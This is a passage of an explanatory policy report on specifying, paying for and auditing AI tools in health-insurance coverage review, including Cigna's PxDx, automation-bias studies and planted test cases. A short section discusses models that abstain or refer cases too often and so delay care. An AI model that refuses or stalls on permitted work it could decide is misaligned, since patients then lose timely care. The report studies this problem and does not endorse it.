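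Some of these questions don't need AI. Ordinary code can check from dates whether the patient spent three days as an inpatient. Deciding whether she needs daily skilled care requires reading her therapy notes, which a language model can help search. The simulated payer reviews in *CHI-Bench* involve 9.2 criteria on average and up to 50, so a single yes or no can hide many separate judgements.

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a system like this for medical bills. Code checks the fee rules, and a language model checks only whether the clinical notes support each billed item. The model has to answer that the notes support the item, contradict it or lack a required detail. If it answers "support" or "contradict", it must also quote the words it relied on. If those words don't appear in the notes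 exactly, the software marks the item as incomplete.

They tested four models on 36 invented cases, using a made-up fee schedule modelled on Germany's. With the design, two models got more cases right than when they were given everything at once, but the other two got fewer right, and one of those fell from 35 correct cases to 28. A buyer therefore shouldn't expect separate questions to make a model more accurate. They do make its mistakes easier to find, because a reviewer can see which criterion was at issue and which sentence the model used. Listing the details that the notes had to contain also helped. One model recognised missing information in 13 of 14 items with the list, and in 7 without it.

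Many coverage criteria are too vague to put to a model in this way, and reviewers in the same plan can interpret one policy differently. A developer can't make "daily skilled care" precise without changing what it covers. Coding it as seven therapy notes a week, for example, would add a coverage rule that nobody approved. Some criteria are also proprietary. *Administrative AI* (2026), Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a workshop with insurers, providers and developers, notes that companies selling clinical criteria control them as intellectual property.

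Clinicians should write out examples of records that clearly qualify, and the model should refer every other case to a person. When the criteria are vague, this leaves more cases for people to review. If the company that supplies the criteria won't let patients and auditors read them, the plan shouldn't use a model to apply them.

A length-of-stay forecast can still help a facility order equipment or arrange home care in time. The plan should keep the forecast from anyone who decides coverage or schedules reviews.

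### Labels from people with nothing to gain

Past decisions are the easiest training labels to get, because the insurer already has them. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that a tool trained on them will treat old denials as evidence that the care was inappropriate. Appeal results cover only the few denials that patients contest. Public collections of appeals are also incomplete. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) notes that outcomes often depend on medical records and billing codes that it lacks.

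Independent clinicians should instead judge a sample of full records against the criteria. The sample should include approvals, appealed denials and denials that nobody appealed. The clinicians should not know the original decision, the price or who gains from the answer, and their pay should not depend on their conclusions. A buyer could borrow the clause in New York Public Health Law's *Prohibited practices* that bars companies that hear external appeals from paying their reviewers in any way that encourages them to uphold denials.

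Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, proposed fitting models to the judgements of expert panels that include patient representatives. When a panel splits, the developer should keep the split in the data and train the model to refer similar cases, because recording only the majority vote would make a doubtful case look certain.

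If two clinicians each label 1,000 records, spending half an hour per record at $150 an hour, the labels cost $150,000. That equals the cost to the plan of 30 of the $5,000 stays, and the plan will have to repeat some of the labeling whenever the criteria change.

### Inputs to leave out

A coverage model has no legitimate use for the price of the care, the type of payer, the remaining budget or a length-of-stay forecast. Developers tend to give a model every field they have because more data usually improves prediction, but Hölter and colleagues gave their model only the notes, the billed item and the rule that applied to it.

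Leaving these fields out does not remove the information in them. A facility's name can reveal its daily rate, or that the insurer's parent company owns it. A membership number can reveal whether the plan or a medical group bears the risk. If money influenced the decisions in the training data, a model could learn to use facility names and membership numbers as proxies for the omitted fields.

The developer can remove names and numbers, but not everything that predicts cost. A deep wound, for example, is expensive to treat but is also the reason the patient needs daily nursing. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the developer had left out race, but the tool was still biased because it predicted cost rather than illness. Good labels therefore protect patients more than a long list of banned inputs. The buyer can also change the facility's name in a record and check whether the model's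 answer changes.

Banning fields will also remove some useful facts. For instance, a facility's name may show that it can't provide a certain therapy. The developer can supply that fact without the name.

### Weighing one error against another

Counting all errors equally rates the two versions described earlier the same, because each made 100 errors. Version A wrongly approved 50 requests and wrongly denied 50, while version B wrongly approved 20 and wrongly denied 80. If a wrongful approval costs the plan $5,000 and a wrongful denial costs the patient $20,000, A's errors cost $1.25 million and B's cost $1.7 million. Even with different amounts, A is better whenever a wrongful denial counts for more than a wrongful approval.

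The price of a service is a poor guide to the harm of refusing it. ProPublica describes Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio man whose doctor asked to examine his heart arteries with a catheter, which typically costs about $3,500. EviCore refused twice. It later approved a $315 stress test, and Cupp died of cardiac arrest about 36 hours after having it. Three of four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted thought the catheter examination was appropriate, and the fourth would have started with the stress test. One expert said the examination might have saved Cupp's life if he had received it when his doctor first asked. That is uncertain, but a specification that valued the refusal at $3,500 would have left out most of the possible harm.

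A panel of clinicians and patients should set the weights for each type of service before anyone sees how the versions perform. Humpherys and Jones similarly argue that insurers should set a threshold in advance, based on the consequences of acting and not acting. The weights are for comparing versions and deciding how cautious the software should be, but they must not become a coverage rule, because the plan owes any care that meets the criteria. Choosing A also means giving up the $300,000 that B would have saved before appeals.

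### Approve, ask or refer

The safer design lets the model approve a request, ask for a missing document, or refer the case to a clinician on its own. Letting it deny requests too would save the most staff time, but would be less safe.

Insurers seem to accept the principle, but they have committed to less. In June 2026 their two main associations, AHIP and BCBSA, described their members' voluntary commitments to state regulators in *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026). One heading includes the words "AI Limited to Approvals", but the commitment beneath it is only that a qualified clinician will review denials based on medical necessity, which a plan could do even if its software recommended every denial.

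The same month, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy opposing AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage. Mello and colleagues propose a stricter rule, worded clearly enough to copy into a contract. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a professional assesses harder cases without an AI-written summary and recommendation to deny.

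The specification must also state what happens when the software fails. In the billing system that Hölter and colleagues built, a failed check prevents the software from marking the bill as supported, which is sensible for billing. In a coverage tool, the same design could leave a patient without care because a file would not open, so a failure there should send the case to a person.

Approve-only automation may raise spending. Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests for $5,000 services, and clinicians would refuse 100 of them. If the software approves 700 requests, including 14 that clinicians would have refused, the plan pays $70,000 more for care. The Peterson Health Technology Institute puts a plan's cost of handling each submission at $40 to $50, so the plan saves at most $35,000 on reviews. It loses money overall, although some of those 14 refusals might have been wrongful. The plan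 can limit the loss by having clinicians check a random sample of automatic approvals, and by ending automatic approval for services where too many of the sampled approvals fail the check.

Doctors' offices can also use AI to write persuasive requests, which some participants in the Peterson workshop feared would raise approval rates and spending. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three language models drafted letters for 45 test cases and scored more than 97% on average. The highest-scoring model did better than one of the others mainly because its letters addressed the insurer's likely grounds for refusal. A reviewing model should therefore take its evidence from the notes clinicians wrote during care, not from the letter.

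Document requests can be used to refuse care without saying so. Carelon, EviCore's main competitor, paid $13 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over its reviews. The plaintiffs' allegations included that it set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages, then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and admitted no fault, according to ProPublica. Repeated requests take almost no effort with software, and one provider at the Peterson workshop complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". The specification should allow one request per review, listing every missing document and the criterion it relates to.

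Such requests can prevent denials when they are done well. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, reported that a pilot of its drug-approval tool at the Cleveland Clinic cut denials for missing information by 68%.

Newer tools suggest a next step during the patient's visit. In an example from the Peterson report, a doctor asks for 18 physical therapy sessions and the tool shows that the plan may be able to approve 12 immediately. This is quick, but if the doctor settles for 12, no denial goes on record even if the patient needed 18. The tool should approve the 12 and refer the other six to a clinician, and the plan should keep the original request on file.

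A model that can only refer cases can still delay care, so the contract should set a deadline for the clinician and make the plan bear the cost of missing it. If the patient is already in a nursing facility, coverage should continue until a clinician decides. This coverage costs the plan about $524 a day, which gives it a reason to employ enough reviewers, although it will also pay for some days that don't qualify. If care has not yet begun, the plan should treat an unanswered request as approved once the deadline passes.

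### Changing a threshold

Allowing the analytics team or the vendor to adjust the score above which software approves a request is convenient, but it also lets them increase denials without telling anyone, as former EviCore employees described. One of them told ProPublica that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to review. Aetna did not directly address this but said it never automates medical-necessity denials, and Cigna did not answer questions about it.

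A named clinician whose pay does not depend on savings should approve each change. A log should record the date, the old and new values, the clinical reason and the expected effect on referrals. A shortfall in savings does not count as a clinical reason. The log should also cover new model versions, training data and coverage guidelines, since the AMA wants significant changes to any of these to trigger an audit.

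Freezing everything would also be unsafe. According to ProPublica, a 2018 federal audit found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients by not keeping its cancer guidelines up to date.

These controls slow the plan's response. If a clinic suddenly starts billing for thousands of doubtful skin substitutes, the plan may need to act the same day. The specification can therefore allow an emergency change that expires after two weeks unless the clinician confirms it.

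### When the model should not answer

Buyers like a tool that answers every case, but people have no reason to check a wrong answer that sounds confident. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared how doctors and language models graded answers to clinical questions. The doctors were more likely to decline to grade an answer when the question was harder. The two models that agreed most closely with the doctors never declined.

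The specification should list the cases that the model must refer, such as a patient unlike any in the test data or notes that contradict each other. Missing information alone is not a good enough reason to refer a case. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) points out that most tests of abstention assume a model should decline to answer whenever something is missing, and don't check whether the known facts are already enough to decide. If nursing notes establish that the woman needs skilled care every day, a missing therapy note can't change the answer.

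Humpherys and Jones give the example of their patient with chest discomfort. Suppose the insurer receives only the two harmless diagnoses, with a note that the other possible causes have a combined probability of 30% and risks between 10% and 50%. Her overall risk must then be between 3.1% and 15.1%. Even the lower figure exceeds the 2% needed for a scan, so the software can approve the scan without knowing the other diagnoses.

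A model that abstains too often defeats its purpose and adds delays. The buyer should also check that it refers the right cases. Suppose the model would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and refers 200. Picking 200 cases at random would catch about 10 of those errors, so the model's referrals are useful if they catch 40 but hardly better than chance if they catch 12.

### Paying the vendor

The table shows what four kinds of contract would pay a vendor for denying one doubtful $5,000 request. The fee and the percentage are examples.

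| Payment | Vendor's gain from denying instead of approving | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $50 per request | None | Hurried reviews |
| Flat fee with accuracy penalties | None, and a loss if the denial was wrongful and counts in an audit | Weak audits |
| 20% share of savings | $1,000 if the denial stands | Wrongful denials that nobody appeals |
| Full risk transfer | $5,000, less any later costs the vendor must bear | The same, with more at stake |

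A flat fee for each request received, with accuracy penalties, is usually the best of these. The fee should be the same whether software approves the request or a clinician reviews it, because a fee for each manual review would reward the vendor for referring more cases than necessary.

The size of the penalty needed to deter wrongful denials depends on how the plan counts them. Suppose spending five more minutes on each case costs the vendor $10 per case and prevents one wrongful denial in every 50 cases, so preventing one costs $500. If the plan audits 5% of cases and fines the vendor only for the errors it finds, the fine must exceed $10,000 per error for the extra time to save the vendor money. If the plan instead uses the audit to estimate the errors in all cases and charges for each estimated error, the charge only needs to exceed $500.

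One objection to a flat fee is that it gives the vendor no reason to look for waste. Medicare's recovery auditors, who search for improper payments, offer some evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*, Congress required CMS to pay them contingency fees, which critics say encourage aggressive denials. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, estimated that the programme saved $24 to $29 for every dollar Medicare spent on it, and found no evidence that it harmed the patients most likely to lose care. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, about 90% of the savings came from hospitals admitting fewer patients, not from recovered money.

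This is good evidence for auditing to find waste but much weaker evidence for paying auditors contingency fees. Shi compared hospitals under more and less aggressive auditors, all of whom earned contingency fees, so the study can't show whether salaried auditors would have done as well. The auditors were also trying to recover money for care that patients had already received, whereas a denial in the middle of a nursing-facility stay can end the care.

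The auditors' record on accuracy is worrying. They denied about 35,000 claims in 2019, and providers appealed almost 20,000 of those denials. The first reviewer ruled at least partly for the provider in 56% of the appeals, according to RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings*. Roughly a third of all denials were therefore at least partly overturned at the first appeal.

The auditors must return their fee if they lose at any level of appeal (ICD10monitor, 2017). One auditor's contract also includes a bonus for accuracy. AAPC, an association for medical coders, reports that the fee rises by 0.1% for each percentage point the overturn rate falls below 10%. If 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, an overturn rate of 9% would raise the fee on a $5,000 claim from $750 to $755. A bonus that small is unlikely to change how the auditor works.

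A plan can reward the search for waste without paying for denials. It can charge the vendor for wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials, using the weights set earlier, so that a vendor that approves everything loses money. It can also pay a fixed price for a study of clinics that use a service unusually often. Both options cost more to run than paying the vendor a share of savings, which needs no budget in advance.

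Some laws already restrict these contracts. Kansas Statutes' *Same; unlawful acts; penalties; prior notification requirements, limitations on* (2023) prohibits basing pay for utilization review on the frequency of denials or the costs they avoid. South Dakota Codified Laws' *Certain basis for fees prohibited* (2019) prohibits review companies from charging a percentage of claim savings, and the California Health and Safety Code (2026) has a similar ban for people health plans retain to review claims. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required Medicaid managed care contracts to prohibit paying reviewers in ways that give them an incentive to deny care.

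Minnesota Statutes' *Prohibition of Inappropriate Incentives* (2025) is narrower. It bans incentives based on the number of denials an individual reviewer makes but exempts incentives between health plans and providers, so a plan could still transfer its full risk to a medical group.

Even a flat fee can reward denials if the vendor expects to lose the contract unless spending falls. ProPublica reported that EviCore had to demonstrate savings because its clients would otherwise have little reason to stay. The contract should therefore base renewal on accuracy and timeliness. It should also give outside auditors access to the software and records, and state who pays when the tool causes harm. Mansi and Riedl favour dividing legal responsibility among the makers and users of medical AI, which would give a vendor a reason to warn its client about known faults.

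### Targets for staff

Managers can easily count how many cases a reviewer closes, how often she follows the model and how long patients stay. Targets based on any of these can undermine the rest of the specification, as the reported 1% target at naviHealth could have done. The AMA wants reviewers of AI-informed denials to have the right specialty and no incentive to deny care.

A better measure is how often a reviewer's decisions match those of a second clinician who hasn't seen the reviewer's decisions. Managers can also check whether she cites evidence for each decision and meets legal deadlines. This costs more than counting cases, and it will take months to collect enough results to judge a single reviewer. The same limits should apply to her managers' bonuses, because a manager with a savings target can press reviewers to save money without putting it in writing.

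Insurers in AHIP and BCBSA have pledged that by 2027 at least 80% of approvals will come in real time when doctors submit complete electronic requests. In *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*, the National Health Law Program objects that the pledge does not clearly define "real time" and rewards speed over careful review.

The pledge also counts only approvals. A plan that approves 900 requests, 700 of them in real time, scores 78%. If it had refused 30 of the 200 slower requests, its score would have been just over 80%. Plans should measure speed across all requests, including refused ones.

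### A sample specification for nursing-facility stays

The sample below is for a Medicare Advantage plan that reviews whether members already in a nursing facility still qualify. The numbers are starting points for the plan's clinicians to adjust.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help clinicians check whether a member still meets Medicare's criteria for nursing-facility care. Do not predict her cost or length of stay. |
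| Question | For each criterion, does the record show that she meets it? Copy out the supporting passage. Do not require her to be improving. |
| Inputs | Clinical and therapy notes, her doctor's recommendation and the published criteria. No prices, budgets, payer details, facility names or length-of-stay forecasts. |
| Labels | Two independent clinicians judge each record without knowing the decision or who gains. At least a third of the records are denials that nobody appealed. If the clinicians disagree, the label is "refer". |
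| Errors | When comparing versions of the review process, count one wrongful denial as at least four wrongful approvals. |
| Actions allowed | Approve more days, ask once for missing documents, or refer to a clinician. Never refuse, recommend refusal or draft a denial letter. |
| Cases to refer | Conflicting notes, a missing document that could change the answer, a patient unlike those in the test data, or any software failure. |
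| Timing | A clinician decides within one working day of a referral. Coverage continues until she decides and the member's notice period ends. The clinician sets the next review date from the care plan. |
| Changes | A medical director without savings-based pay approves each change to the model, criteria or thresholds, and logs the date and clinical reason. Staff rerun the test records first. |
| Vendor pay | A flat fee per request, less a charge for each wrongful denial or approval that audits estimate. No share of savings. Renewal does not depend on savings. |
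| Staff measures | Agreement with a second clinician's blind review, evidence cited and deadlines met. No targets for denials, length of stay or agreement with the model. |
| Records | Keep every version, input, output and final decision. Give members the criteria and passages used in their case, and let outside auditors test the model. |

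## Making human review of denials a real check

The sample specification sends every potential denial to a clinician. Most insurers say they already work this way, and many states require it. The review protects a patient only if the clinician would probably notice a wrong recommendation and reverse it. To do that, the clinician needs evidence that could prove the recommendation wrong, enough time to read it, and no reason to avoid disagreeing with it.

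### Cigna's PxDx system

In autumn 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, and one of its medical directors signed a letter calling the test not medically necessary. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that this medical director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

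His claim had gone through PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had listed certain tests and treatments, and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software checked the codes on claims for these procedures against the list, paid the claims that matched, and grouped the rest into batches for a medical director to deny. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these batches without opening a patient's file, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

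These denials saved Cigna money because they were quick to issue. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay for a minor test. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. At $200 per denial, processing would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings. Cigna added the test. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

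Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying clinicians faster. In a longer statement on its website, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost services, that patients have already received the care, and that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a failed claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and does not use AI, that medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny them, and that the savings go to its clients.

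The 94% figure describes the claims the software paid, but the dispute is about what doctors did with the other 6%. Cigna's point about savings is stronger, because many employers fund their own health plans and hire Cigna only to run them, so the employer keeps the money when Cigna denies a claim. But Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, was certain it had also raised Cigna's profits.

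PxDx is the oldest kind of review software, so a plan's doctors can end up merely signing denials even without AI. A longer look at the same screen might not have helped van Terheyden, because billing codes don't include a doctor's reasons for ordering a test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. When codes don't match, a plan can ask for a corrected code or the clinical notes before anyone declares the care unnecessary.

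### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that PxDx had made the decision instead. Cigna answered that it had kept the promise, because medical directors used PxDx and signed the denials.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading on March 31, 2025. He wrote in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA to proceed. He also allowed a claim under California's unfair competition law, reasoning that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.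 At this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true.

The order also narrowed the case. Drozd dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the services. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, also lost their other claims because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used PxDx on their bills, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients usually can't see how an insurer reached a decision, which makes a defective review hard to challenge.

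In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. It also admits that it denied some claims from two of the remaining plaintiffs after PxDx review. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna maintains that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate without offering another. Nobody could read all of that information in 1.2 seconds, so records of when directors signed their batches would be useful evidence.

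According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and two plaintiffs remained. The parties were sharing witness interviews with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut. They asked the judge to set deadlines of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs' class certification brief and January 11, 2027 for Cigna's response. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027 and had not yet ruled on whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed the claims.

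### How a recommendation affects the person checking it

A clinician with plenty of time may still accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the biased model had relied on, which could have exposed the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

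Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

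Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. After statistical adjustment, these doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, which would be about 28 points lower on those three cases if the whole loss came from them.

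None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers. A reviewer applies written criteria to a fairly narrow range of services, so she may learn where the software tends to fail. But her position is worse in other ways. The doctors in the experiments had no manager counting their cases. A treating doctor may also see her patient get worse after a mistake, while an insurer's reviewer rarely hears about a wrongful denial unless someone appeals. Mansi and Riedl argue that efforts to make medical AI safer concentrate on the treating doctor and miss this setting. All 11 of the lawsuits they classified as involving clinical decisions concerned tools used by insurers, state agencies or others outside the doctor's office.

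The experiments also contained far more errors than a good model would make, and people are worse at noticing rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching pictures for an object missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a medical record is a different task, but a reviewer who has just agreed with 200 sound recommendations is probably less alert to an error in the next one. Insurance reviewers are therefore likely at least as prone to automation bias as the doctors in these studies, though nobody has measured the difference.

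### The time a review takes

Suppose a plan issues 60,000 denials a year, the same number that a single Cigna doctor reportedly signed in a month. A full-time reviewer works about 1,700 hours a year, and the costs below assume $150 an hour.

| Time per denial | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 20 | 0.01 | $3,000 |
| 4 minutes | 4,000 | 2.4 | $600,000 |
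| 10 minutes | 10,000 | 5.9 | $1.5 million |
| 20 minutes | 20,000 | 11.8 | $3 million |

Ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $25 per denial. That is small compared with the cost of ten days in a nursing facility, about $5,000, and a plan that says it can't afford the review should have to explain why. For nerve tests, the $25 is nearly a fifth of the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each one, and obtaining records and sending letters would add to the cost. If a proper review costs more than the service, the plan should pay the claim.

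An auditor can divide the hours a plan's reviewers worked by the number of denials the plan issued to find the most time they could have spent on each case, on average. A low average is strong evidence that nobody read the records, though reviewers who had enough time may not have read them either.

Average review times can also hide how much harder it is to disagree with a proposed denial than to accept it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Day said that colleagues kept pace by pasting in denial wording, while she read studies and patients' records. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which would probably have led to a denial.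 She said her managers warned her in late 2020 that she could be fired if she didn't work faster.

Cigna gave each task a "handle time". Angry Bear's *Click and close*, a blog post about the investigation, gives it as four minutes for a prior authorization in early 2022. Cigna said the handle time was the average time its doctors took, but Day and others understood it as a maximum.

Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to agree with a nurse's recommended denial, because the wording is ready, and 20 minutes to overturn it. If she must average four minutes per case, she can overturn at most one case in nine, or 11%. If 20% of the recommendations are wrong, she needs to average 5.6 minutes to correct them all, so the four-minute target limits corrections even if the manager who set it didn't intend that.

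The pressure on reviewers increases if speed affects their pay. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*, Day said Cigna used review speed to decide raises and bonuses, while the company said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. But Cigna sent the monthly figures to more than 70 of its doctors so they could compare their totals, according to PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public insurance and republished the article. Cigna also said it expects thorough and independent reviews. A plan that wants such reviews should leave both speed and denials out of reviewers' pay, and base workloads on the measured time needed to overturn a recommendation properly.

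### Designing the review

It is safest for the clinician to decide before she sees what the software found. In the case of the woman with the broken hip, the clinician would read the notes, record whether the patient still needs daily skilled care, and explain why. The software would then show its evidence. The clinician could change her answer, but the system would keep both versions so that an auditor could see how often she changed it after seeing the evidence, and in which direction.

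The evidence for this order is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 82% when the clinician's opinion came first and 85% when the AI's output did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians without AI, who scored 75%.

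Reviewers who decide before seeing the software's advice may therefore lose some good advice along with the bad. That loss is acceptable in coverage review if the software can approve care by itself, because the reviewer's main job is then to catch mistakes that would deny patients care. Deciding first also takes more time, so a plan could require it only for cases that may end in denial.

If the software approves the clear cases and refers the rest to a reviewer, she knows that it did not approve any case she receives, even if the plan hides its opinion from her. The plan can weaken this hint by mixing in unlabelled cases that the software would have approved.

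She also needs a minimum set of documents. For a nursing-facility stay, this would include the recent nursing and therapy notes, the doctor's recommendation and the coverage criteria. The system should reject a denial if she hasn't opened them. She can still click through without reading, so her written reasons matter too. She should name the criterion the patient fails, quote the passage that shows it, and address the strongest evidence for coverage, rather than just write "not medically necessary."

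A matching specialty helps a reviewer recognise the relevant clinical evidence. *Insurance denials* (Fairchild, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the heads of academic neonatology divisions, who oversee intensive care for newborns, about calls in which a treating doctor defends a request to an insurer's doctor. Of the 60 respondents, 68% reported that the insurer's "peer" was often not a neonatologist. Because specialists are scarce and waiting for one can delay care, a plan can let any qualified clinician approve a request and reserve specialists for possible denials.

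These peer-to-peer calls can correct mistakes. Only 23% of respondents said the calls rarely led to payment, which Fairchild and colleagues take as a sign that insurers should have covered many of the services without a call. Some doctors may instead have supplied facts that the original request lacked. Fewer than half of the division heads answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

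77% of respondents also complained that the calls take doctors away from patients. Several said their hospitals wrote off denied payments to spare doctors' time. A plan that reverses denials mainly through calls therefore favours patients whose doctors can spare an hour. The reviewer should offer the call before issuing a denial, at a time the treating doctor can manage, and should have the authority to approve the care during the call. If the doctor can't take part, the reviewer should decide from the record and not treat the missed call as agreement.

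### Telling a check from a signature

Four signs suggest that a review has become a formality, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree with almost every proposed denial | The model is very accurate | Whether they catch planted errors |
| Reviews last seconds | The reviewer read the file earlier, or a date settled the case | Document logs and the type of case |
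| Many denials give identical reasons | Many patients failed the same clear criterion | Whether the quoted evidence comes from each patient's record |
| Reviewers overturn approvals but rarely denials | The software approves too readily | A second clinician's blind review of both |

Identical wording across denials used to be a good warning sign that reviewers hadn't read the cases. A language model can now write a different explanation for each of 60,000 unread cases, so varied explanations are weak evidence of careful review.

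An insurer can fairly reply that high agreement reflects a good model. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches every mistake agrees with 98% of the proposals, and one who signs off on them all without reading agrees with 100%. That difference is too small to show which kind of reviewer the plan has, especially if nobody knows how many proposals were wrong.

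A plan can use planted test cases to check whether its reviewers catch wrong denials. It takes old records that independent clinicians have already judged, changes the names and dates, and puts them into the reviewer's normal queue. In 40 of them, the patient met the criteria but the file contains a proposed denial. If the plan's software never proposes denials, the file can instead contain a summary that leaves out the decisive therapy note. In another 40, the patient did not meet the criteria, so a reviewer can't pass by approving every case.

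A reviewer who catches 36 of the 40 errors has a catch rate of 90%, plus or minus about nine percentage points, while one who signs everything catches none. At ten minutes each, the 80 cases take a reviewer about 13 hours a year. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The extra errors may also keep reviewers more alert because they see mistakes more often.

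The plan should tell reviewers that it uses test cases, without saying which ones they are, and must keep the test cases out of real patients' files. Outside clinicians should choose the cases, because the plan could otherwise plant only easy errors. Some cases should resemble the newborn's file that Day corrected. In others, the correct decision should depend on one sentence deep in the notes, such as a therapist's warning that the patient can't get out of bed safely. If a reviewer misses most of the planted errors, another clinician should recheck the real denials that reviewer signed in the same period, starting with those for patients who still need the care.

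## Auditing denials and testing the model

Planted test cases show whether a plan's reviewers catch errors, but not how many of its real denials are wrong. To estimate that number, independent clinicians have to compare a random sample of denied patients' records with the coverage criteria. Auditors need further tests, some of them on the model itself, to find out whether the payer's financial interest influences the denials.

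### What appeals leave unknown

In the earlier example, patients appealed 100 of 1,000 denials and won 80 of the appeals. If every appeal was decided correctly, 80 of those 100 denials were wrongful. Nobody has checked the other 900, so the wrongful share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8%, if those 900 were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrongful.

A random sample narrows that range a lot. Suppose clinicians who don't know what the plan decided re-review 200 of the denials and find 26 wrongful. That is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample) of about 8% to 18%. The best estimate is then that 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrongful, and that appeals left 50 of them uncorrected.

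National appeal figures leave almost as much uncertainty. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million advance requests that insurers denied in full or in part. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives separate rates for three kinds of facility in June 2024. The last column below repeats the calculation from the example.

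| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
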